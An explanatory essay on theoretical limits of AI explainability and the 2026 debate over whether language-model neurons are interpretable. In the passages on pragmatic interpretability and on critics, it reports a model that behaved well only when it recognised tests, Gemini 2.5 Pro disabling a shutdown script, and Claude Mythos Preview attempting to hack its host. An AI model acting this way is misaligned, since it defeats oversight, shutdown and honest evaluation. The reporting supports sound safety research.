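Even without the constant, 10,000 bits is only about 1,400 characters at seven bits per character, which takes a little over a minute to read. For an explanation to be too long to read, the gap between complexity and log perplexity must be far larger.

Randomness in the outputs doesn't create such a gap. If the correct output is a record of 40,000 fair coin tosses, its complexity is almost always close to 40,000 bits, but no model can get its average log perplexity below 40,000 bits either. The bound is therefore zero, and "every sequence is equally likely" is a complete explanation.

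Arbitrary facts can make a complete explanation of a model much longer than its log perplexity. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) points out that a source with two possible messages conveys at most one bit per message, however complex the messages are. A model that has learned both messages has a log perplexity of about one bit. If each message has a complexity of 40,000 bits, any completely faithful explanation needs about 40,000 bits, because it has to contain the messages.

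The theorem also can't require an explanation much longer than the shortest description of the environment's own probabilities. According to *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), the average complexity of the outputs is at most their entropy plus the complexity of the source, up to a constant. Entropy is the lowest average log perplexity that any model can reach, and subtracting it from this bound leaves only the complexity of the source, up to a constant.

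For human language, that description is probably long, because good answers depend on many names, dates and exceptions. But nobody can calculate its length, and Suzuki and Wang only hypothesize that it is long. Their evidence is that computers generated poor text until large language models arrived.

The bound is weakest for short outputs, a case Suzuki and Wang do not discuss. A program can always print an output by containing it, so the output's complexity, and therefore the minimum length the theorem sets for an explanation, can't be much greater than the output's length. A yes-or-no diagnosis is one bit, so after the constant is subtracted, the theorem implies nothing about how long an explanation of it must be. If a model always gives the same reply to a certain prompt, quoting that reply is a completely faithful explanation in Suzuki and Wang's sense, though it gives no reason for the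 reply.

The theorem can require a longer explanation when many cases are pooled, because one explanation then has to account for a long list of answers. An efficient code can list which of the 14,199 pneumonia patients died in roughly 7,100 bits, or 0.5 bits per patient. On these records, the theorem therefore can't require more than about 1,000 characters of explanation, even for a model that predicts every death. It gives no reason to think that a good pneumonia model has to be opaque, which fits with the success of the ten-parameter model.

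Suzuki and Wang mention that outputs can be made longer by adding the model's internal values to them. The theorem then also covers explanations of the model's internals. It could require a long explanation even of a yes-or-no classifier, but only if the explanation is meant to reproduce all those values.

### Length and understanding

Suzuki and Wang use length in place of interpretability because it is much easier to define. They argue that people can only understand an explanation if it is reasonably short, so ruling out short explanations rules out understandable ones. This is convincing for very long explanations. A model's code and weights together are a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour, but a small language model with seven billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits even when each parameter is rounded to four bits. Someone reading day and night at an average speed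 gets through about four billion bits a year, so they would need seven years to finish.

Suzuki and Wang argue that when the theorem rules out a short explanation, it also rules out a long, repetitive one that would be easy to follow, because a repetitive explanation can be compressed into a short one.

Their reply doesn't cover long, well-organised explanations. A complete description of a telephone directory with a million random ten-digit numbers needs about 33 million bits for the numbers alone. Nobody could memorise it, but anyone can look up a name in seconds and check the result. A long explanation of a model might be usable in the same way if it had a good index and each question needed only a few entries. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it also doesn't show that such an index exists for a language model.

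Conversely, a short explanation may be no help. A complete and faithful description of a perfect chess player needs only the rules, which fit on a few pages, and an instruction to examine every possible continuation and choose a move that guarantees the best result. No person or computer could carry out that instruction. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, and Suzuki and Wang list computing time as a subject for future work.

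The mathematician and software developer Stephen Wolfram bases a different argument on computing time. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to run every step. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) summarises Wolfram's argument that forcing machine learning to be understandable would cut it off from the power of such processes. If he is right, people could have a short, complete description of a model and still be unable to predict what it will do. But this wouldn't make every question about the model equally hard. Someone who can't predict any of a chess program's games can still prove that it never makes an illegal move.

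### The complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, had already used Kolmogorov complexity to prove a simpler result. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes a model f, and let g be a proposed explanation, also in the form of a function. Then

if K(g) < K(f) − c, there is an input x for which f(x) ≠ g(x)

where c is a constant. The proof takes only a few lines. If g agreed with f on every input, the two would be the same function. The short program for g would then compute f as well, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

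The proof guarantees only one disagreement between a short explanation and the model. Suppose a model approves every applicant with an income above a certain level, plus anyone who enters one secret, random password of 1,000 characters. Any complete description of the model must include the password, so it must be long. The income rule alone is wrong only for lower-income applicants who enter the password. It is an excellent explanation for most purposes, but a security inspector would want to know about the exception.

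Rao's theorem also depends on the particular model. A model with many pointless quirks needs a long description even if a simple model would do the job equally well, so someone who wants a shorter description might just replace the model. In complex environments, replacing it with another model that performs well would not avoid a long description, because Suzuki and Wang's inequality applies to every such model.

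Rao also works out how quickly a table of predictions grows. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, the output never changes faster than the inputs, and we accept errors of up to 0.05. We can divide the range of inputs into equal cells and list one output for each. One input needs 10 cells, two inputs need 225, and ten inputs need about 10¹⁵. Many functions have much shorter descriptions. A linear formula for ten inputs, for example, needs only eleven numbers. Explaining the model near a single case is also easier. The output can't change by more than 0.05 within a distance of 0.05 from that case, so one number describes it to within the accepted error.

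Rao uses the gap theorem to derive a trilemma for regulators, who cannot simultaneously have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. The proof shows that a simple explanation of a sufficiently complex model contains some error, but whether that error is negligible depends on how we measure it. An explanation that is wrong about one input in a million fails a worst-case test, but its average error is tiny.

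### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Cheng makes the stronger claim that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones people cannot explain. The proof is by contradiction. If people could fully explain a language model, they would have a set of readable rules that describes its behaviour on all inputs. These rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program from the 1980s that applied if-then rules collected from human experts. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so the full explanation cannot exist.

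The weak step is the one about expert systems. The rule sets people wrote by interviewing experts were weaker than language models, but a proof would need to show that every possible rule set is weaker. A language model is itself a program made of exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers. Writing them all out would produce a rule set as capable as the model but far too long to read. The argument therefore depends on how long a readable set of rules can be, and Cheng sets no limit. Suzuki and Wang's theorem fills this gap by relating length to performance, under assumptions that they state.

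The conclusion is also broader than the argument supports. Even if no readable set of rules covers everything a language model does, some valuable abilities might have short descriptions. Adding two large numbers is useful, and schoolchildren learn the rules for it. Perfect chess play would be very valuable, and it also has a short description.

Cheng's other reason is that the variables in a language model all influence one another continuously, while human language and logic work with separate symbols. This doesn't establish an impossibility either. The planets all pull on one another continuously, and Newton's law describes that pull in one line. Language models also run on digital computers, which store every value with a finite number of digits. Cheng's historical evidence does make it plausible that much of a language model's skill is hard to capture in short rules. Cheng also accepts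 that partial explanations have scientific and safety value.

### Partial explanations for a stated purpose

These results still allow a short explanation that is exactly right about part of a model's behaviour. For the college model that predicted extracurricular activities, "every honours student gets a prediction of one activity" is short and always true. The inequality doesn't apply to this statement, because the statement isn't enough to reconstruct the predictions for other students.

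Allowing small errors everywhere helps less. An explanation that gives a probability for every output is itself a model and a completely faithful explanation of itself, so the inequality applies to it too. When the outputs have a complexity of 40,000 bits, a 1,000-bit explanation must have a log perplexity of at least about 39,000, again ignoring the constant, compared with 30,000 for the original model. A short explanation must therefore either predict much worse than the model or leave out part of its behaviour. Suzuki and Wang suggest explaining only the behaviour that matters for an application, or using a simpler model where its lower performance is acceptable.

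*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows how a partial explanation can support an exact claim. Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies the numbers it has weighted most heavily. The researchers used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network.

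| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Split the network into its main parts and check each part | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the account of how the parts work | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first. Its guarantee is lower because the explanation is incomplete, and the proof assumes that whatever is left out causes as many errors as possible. The explanation is still good enough for someone who only needs to know that the network is right at least 95% of the time. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this approach for judging explanations of a network's mechanism, regardless of how researchers found them. More accurate explanations lead to higher guarantees, and simpler ones lead to shorter proofs.

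The approach may be hard to extend to larger networks. Gross and colleagues found that the unexplained remainders usually have little effect on the output, but a proof must allow for the worst way they could combine. These allowances grow quickly as a network gains parts, so the guarantee can become worthless even when the network works well. The networks in this study had only one layer, while large language models have dozens.

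## The 2026 dispute over whether a language model's neurons can be read

Gross and colleagues could prove facts about their networks partly because each had only one layer. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most individual neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the inside of AI models. Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". The hope is that reading a network will let people find out why AI agents misbehave and stop it.

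Other specialists thought the essay changed little. Much of the disagreement is about how broad a conclusion the evidence supports. Labelling the parts of a network is easier than tracing how those parts produce a particular behaviour, and tracing one behaviour is much easier than understanding the whole model.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

To interpret a neuron, researchers collect the inputs that produce its strongest outputs and look for something those inputs share. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, did this for InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They also followed the connections between neurons and found circuits that detect a circle from its curves, a car from its wheels and windows, and a dog's head from its eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The network was easier to understand than they had expected.

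Some neurons, however, respond to unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. The most famous one responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one possible explanation for it. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

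In an example with four neurons, A to D, each concept switches on two of them. The example extends one in *The Story So Far*, an overview of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

| Concept | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bread | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Violin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Four neurons form six pairs, so there is room for two more concepts, and 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. But no single neuron identifies one concept. Neuron A, for example, responds to both cats and chairs. Different combinations of concepts can also activate the same neurons. A cat next to a loaf of bread switches on all four, and so does a chair next to a violin. The scheme therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time, which is plausible for language, since a sentence rarely mentions more than a few things.

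If networks work like this, we can't understand them by reading neurons one at a time. The network would perform just as well if we shuffled the concepts among the pairs, so we learn nothing about cats or chairs from the fact that they share a neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders as the remedy

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the list of neuron outputs a, converts it into a much longer list h, and then rebuilds the original from h:

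h = max(0, W a + b) and â = V h + c

Training sets the weights W and V and the constants b and c to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ hᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt outputs. The second is a penalty that keeps most entries of h at zero, and λ sets its strength. In the four-neuron example, a successful autoencoder would have one entry for cats, which rebuilds the pattern 1, 1, 0, 0. Researchers could then study that entry instead of neuron A. The autoencoder still couldn't distinguish a cat with bread from a chair with a violin, since both readings need two entries and have the same penalty.

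Two results from 2023 made this detour look necessary. Anthropic's researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater had no hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata had started used one language model to explain another's neurons, and by its most generous measure about 1.7% of them were interpretable. Autoencoders seemed to do far better, and one trained on a model with 512 neurons found a feature for God.

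The enthusiasm faded over the next two years. *The Story So Far* recounts that different teams got different features from the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text unrelated to religion. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a single layer's outputs with those rebuilt by the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Autoencoders could even find readable-looking features in networks with random weights. They are still used, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a new variety.

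### Tracing one answer with an attribution graph

A list of labelled features does not show how a model arrives at an answer. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers tried to show this with attribution graphs. They trained a substitute for part of the network, built from features similar to an autoencoder's. For a single prompt, they drew each active feature as a point, with arrows showing how much it directly raised or lowered others. They then removed the weakest influences.

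In the best-known example, a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this causal claim, the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California. The answer changed to "Sacramento", which supports the claim.

The researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so the Dallas graph does not show how the model would answer a question about the capital of a fictional state. In late 2025, in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the index of this research, Anthropic still wrote of language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

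### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

Cammarata helped establish the view he now rejects. He argues that researchers misread their main examples, and that they can study a network's own neurons without first training an autoencoder to untangle them.

One of those examples was the neuron for cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. Another example was a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of those neurons, for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers it. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

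Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training photographs the same. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer of the new version easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, neurons in the small versions should have mixed unrelated things more often. Instead they represented broader categories, so a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car while a large one had separate neurons for specific cars. This size comparison is probably his best evidence, because the two explanations predict different results, though it comes from image models.

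Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining odd neurons arise through what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect something closely related to what it already detects, then something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might take "iy" and "do it yourself" for an arbitrary mixture.

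His headline figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. They count neuron poles, and a formula shows what these are. In recent language models, a neuron usually computes its output as

output = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the list of numbers that the layer receives for the current token, and g and u are the neuron's two sets of weights. The first factor acts as a gate. If g · x is −5, the gate is about −0.03 and the neuron's output is close to zero. If g · x is 5, the gate is about 4.97, and the output is about 9.9 when u · x is 2 and about −9.9 when u · x is −2. Strong positive and strong negative outputs can mean different things, so Cammarata counts them as separate poles.

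He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He found similar results in much larger models, such as Kimi K3.

Cammarata qualifies these numbers in many ways. They depend on how weak an output can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat", which his tool had missed because it covered only the preceding text. He included an overall score mainly because early readers felt lost without one, and he describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

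The models, the tools and the standard all changed between the 1.7% and 90% results, so the rise does not measure progress on a single scale. The new standard is also flexible, because a determined reader can find a link between almost any two things. A shared V shape could be the real explanation of the cat-and-car neuron or a story that someone made up afterwards. Researchers could test the explanation by using it to predict something new, such as that the neuron will respond to V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars.

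### Goodfire's tests of prediction

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, ran tests of this sort on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). Each layer of such a model contains many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

They first asked how many neurons matter at any moment. For every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss (its average log perplexity) rose by 2.9%. A rise of that size would lower a token's probability from 12.5% to 11.8%.

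A small average effect can hide serious damage in particular cases. Bushnaq had warned about scoring interpretability methods this way. Destroying 95% of the circuits in a model as large as GPT-4 might not change its outputs much, because the remaining 5% could be enough to get many of the most common tokens roughly right. The circuits for rare and difficult cases would be gone, and those may be the cases a safety researcher cares about. Tigges and colleagues describe the effect on the model's abilities as modest.

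Tigges and colleagues next sorted each neuron's activity into modes. They traced which earlier neurons activate it and how later neurons use its output, then grouped the occasions on which it has the same role. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

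Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model received only the description and had to use it in several ways:

- It judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It estimated the neuron's output token by token. When the neuron was firing strongly, these estimates repaired 73% of the damage from switching it off.
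- It wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the first test fairly easy. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages in which it fires and 95% of those in which it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge flags 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and 4,995 of the others, so only about 2% of its flags are correct. Distinguishing passages that make the Colorado neuron fire from similar passages that don't would be a harder and more informative test.

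The second result uses the formula

recovery = (loss with neuron off − loss with estimated outputs) / (loss with neuron off − lowest loss the repair could reach)

If switching off a neuron raised the loss from 2.00 to 2.10, undoing 73% of the increase would bring it down to about 2.03. This is a good test because a vague description could not supply the right numbers, but it covers only strong firing. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their range, and that descriptions become less precise as the firing gets weaker.

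### Tests by other researchers

Later that month, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) reversed Goodfire's first test in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Goodfire had fixed the number of neurons and measured the loss. The group allowed the loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons a model needed for each token. They tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which have no router and use all their neurons for every token.

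In all four dense families, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed more of them in total.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
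| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A person reading one neuron description per second would need more than three days to read the 286,000 descriptions for a single token in the largest Gemma model. So even perfect labels would not let anyone follow everything the model does.

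The group also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out the Qwen model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues did not change. If we include its neurons, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. A more efficient rule, which ranks all the neurons together, needs 12%.

The group also found that neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet checked this in Goodfire's model, where the router depends much less on what the token is. They also have not tested Cammarata's figure of 90%, although they plan to. The title of their post is stronger than its results, which concern how many neurons are active, not whether each has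 one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, are more favourable to neurons. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Most earlier researchers had looked at what makes a neuron fire, whereas Shone and Dunlap looked at what it adds to the model's output. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds

output × w

to the model's running total for the current token, where w is a list of numbers that training has fixed. Only the size and sign of the contribution can change from one prompt to another.

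One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description based on what makes the neuron fire did not mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

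This answers part of the case against neurons, but it uses a different test from Goodfire's. A full description of a neuron has to cover both what activates it and what it adds. Knowing that a neuron adds "John" does not tell us when it will do so, and nobody would guess from that label that the trigger is a password cracker.

Shone and Dunlap also studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, which fits the older view that knowledge is spread out. But most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still interpret them.

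### What the critics dispute

MIT Technology Review gathered reactions soon after the essay appeared. According to the summary in *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it makes the underlying problems no easier, though he has defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said that it does not significantly change the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely.

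These reactions came before the November experiments, which make "hunch" seem too harsh a word for the claim about labels. The experiments do much less to answer Hilton's point. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because Cammarata is counting neurons with one main job and Hilton is estimating how much of the model's workings anyone understands. Hilton's figure is hard to check because there is no agreed unit of understanding.

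A doctor can understand the whole of Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model by reading the graph for each of its 56 terms, because the model simply adds the terms together. Labelling each neuron may not be enough to explain a language model, because one neuron's output changes what thousands of later neurons compute. Cammarata himself says that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some readers have taken his claims too far.

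Researchers can even label a feature correctly and still choose the wrong remedy. *The Story So Far* describes how Anthropic investigated overly aggressive actions by its model Claude Mythos Preview, such as attempts to hack the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time, but blocking them made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise and avoid risky actions.

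Tracing how the parts work together would have revealed this, and researchers can do that for some narrow behaviours. Inneratom-ai credit the research group Transluce with showing, a year earlier, that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful. About 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. Researchers have also traced how a model adds two numbers. But each trace covers only a behaviour that someone thought to examine, much as changing the asthma entry would have tested the pneumonia network for only one known pattern.

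Safety researchers originally wanted more than this. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) compares Goodfire's results with the aims of an early paper on language-model circuits. The hope was to reverse-engineer models so thoroughly that people could explain harmful behaviour and perhaps anticipate it in systems that nobody had built yet. That requires knowing what a model will do in situations unlike any in the test data, and descriptions that work on ordinary text are only indirect evidence about such situations. Suzuki and Wang's theorem is also relevant to this aim, because it limits complete explanations but not labels or narrow traces.

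### Pragmatic interpretability

Nanda had given up on near-complete understanding before the essay appeared. In a 2025 interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said the idea "hasn't really panned out". That December, Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team had moved from reverse-engineering networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team picks a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finds a measurable task on current models that stands in for it (a proxy task), and tries the simplest methods first.

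His main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. The researchers compared its internal activity on two kinds of prompt and calculated

v = activity when told "you're in a test" − activity when told it is talking to a real user

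They then subtracted v from the model's activity during the tests, a technique called steering. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This partly repaired a broken safety test without anyone having to know what the individual neurons were doing.

Nanda's team drew a similar lesson from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. For months it made autoencoders better at rebuilding a network's activity without learning whether they were useful. It then tried them on practical tasks. As Nanda explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses. But simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" to one of these methods, the linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a network's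 internal values that researchers fit to labelled examples.

The team sometimes studies a model's behaviour without looking inside it. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was treating this instruction as conflicting with the instruction to solve the problems. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time. The evidence therefore includes the effect of an intervention, the changed prompt, as well as the model's written reasoning.

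A proxy task can reward the wrong thing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges this with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would score well on a benchmark full of them but miss strategic deception. One reader objected that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that nobody could have said in advance what Newton's or Darwin's work would be good for. The team agrees that curiosity should guide part of the field, but recommends checking after about two weeks whether an open-ended project has produced anything testable.

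Neurons can be judged by the same practical standard. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer models worked about as well as trained methods and required no training. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how the methods hid it.

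## Explanations found in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. A brain scan consists of many small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 volumes in a scan of 10,000 will seem to respond by chance. Statisticians know how to correct for this, but the standard analyses of the time omitted the correction.

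*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that research on neural networks has a similar weakness. It recommends testing a method on a system that cannot contain the mechanism in question, such as a network with random weights, to see whether the method still produces an explanation. Many methods do. In an early example, heat maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. Later researchers have found other examples among probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits.

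### What a random network already contains

One experiment in the paper uses BERT, an older language model, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The researchers fitted a linear probe to each layer to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Every layer gave much better results than guessing, which might suggest that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. They then fitted the same probes to 100 copies of BERT with random weights and calculated

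p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If seven of the 100 random networks matched the trained one, p would be 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test did not distinguish any layer of the trained network from the random networks.

A random network can carry information about sentiment because it treats each word consistently. If "dreadful" always produces one pattern of numbers and "delightful" another, a probe can learn to tell the patterns apart, even though the network was never trained.

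Training made more difference in other tasks. Probes identified parts of speech more accurately from the middle layers of the trained network than from the random networks. Another experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of a small model, Pythia-160m, as it processed their names. A probe on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. The layers had therefore learned something about geography, but much less than one would infer from the probe's accuracy alone.

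### Readable features without training

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
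- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- a model with random weights but the original embeddings
- a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so that even repeated words had nothing in common

The researchers scored a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, a language model wrote an explanation based on passages in which the feature was active. The model then received the explanation and passages with some tokens highlighted, and judged whether those tokens activated the feature. The researchers summarised its performance as an AUC.

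In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smallest models. An earlier study of one-layer models had also found that such scores could be used to distinguish trained networks from random ones, so the problem may get worse as models get larger.

The features themselves were different. In the untrained network, one feature responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". These are easy to explain and easy to score well on, but they only detect a word that is already in the text. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activity,

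H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on token i. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, and some features had both high entropy and a good explanation. Random networks mostly had features tied to one or a few tokens, in late layers as well as early ones.

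The explanations could also describe simple features poorly enough to mislead anyone who read only the explanations. One feature in a random network responded to the letters "lat", but the language model described it as common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives "found in various contexts". In the trained network, a feature was described as economic concepts, development and business, but its three strongest examples were all of the word "Development", twice alone and once with "Authority".

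Why would random weights leave readable features at all? Suppose a token's numbers x combine the patterns of a few concepts, so that x = Dz. Here D contains one pattern per concept, and z is a long list, mostly zeros, of which concepts are present. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The patterns are different, but the same short list z still describes the token. An autoencoder may therefore recover structure that was already in the language. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more. The problem may be less severe outside language, since an earlier study of chess found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

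Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, though this does not mean they learn nothing.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and did about as well at editing a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). One restricted version could still adjust each random direction by up to about 37 degrees, so it had some freedom to learn. Even so, the small gap makes these scores weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

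Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones, so the 71% figure did not reflect the loss of the rare ones.

### Many explanations for one tiny network

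Comparison with a random network can show that an explanation reflects something learned, but several incompatible explanations might pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

The main example is a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, but many other combinations of logical steps give the same answer.

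Méloux and colleagues first tested the possible circuits, removing the rest of the network each time. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' actual values. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

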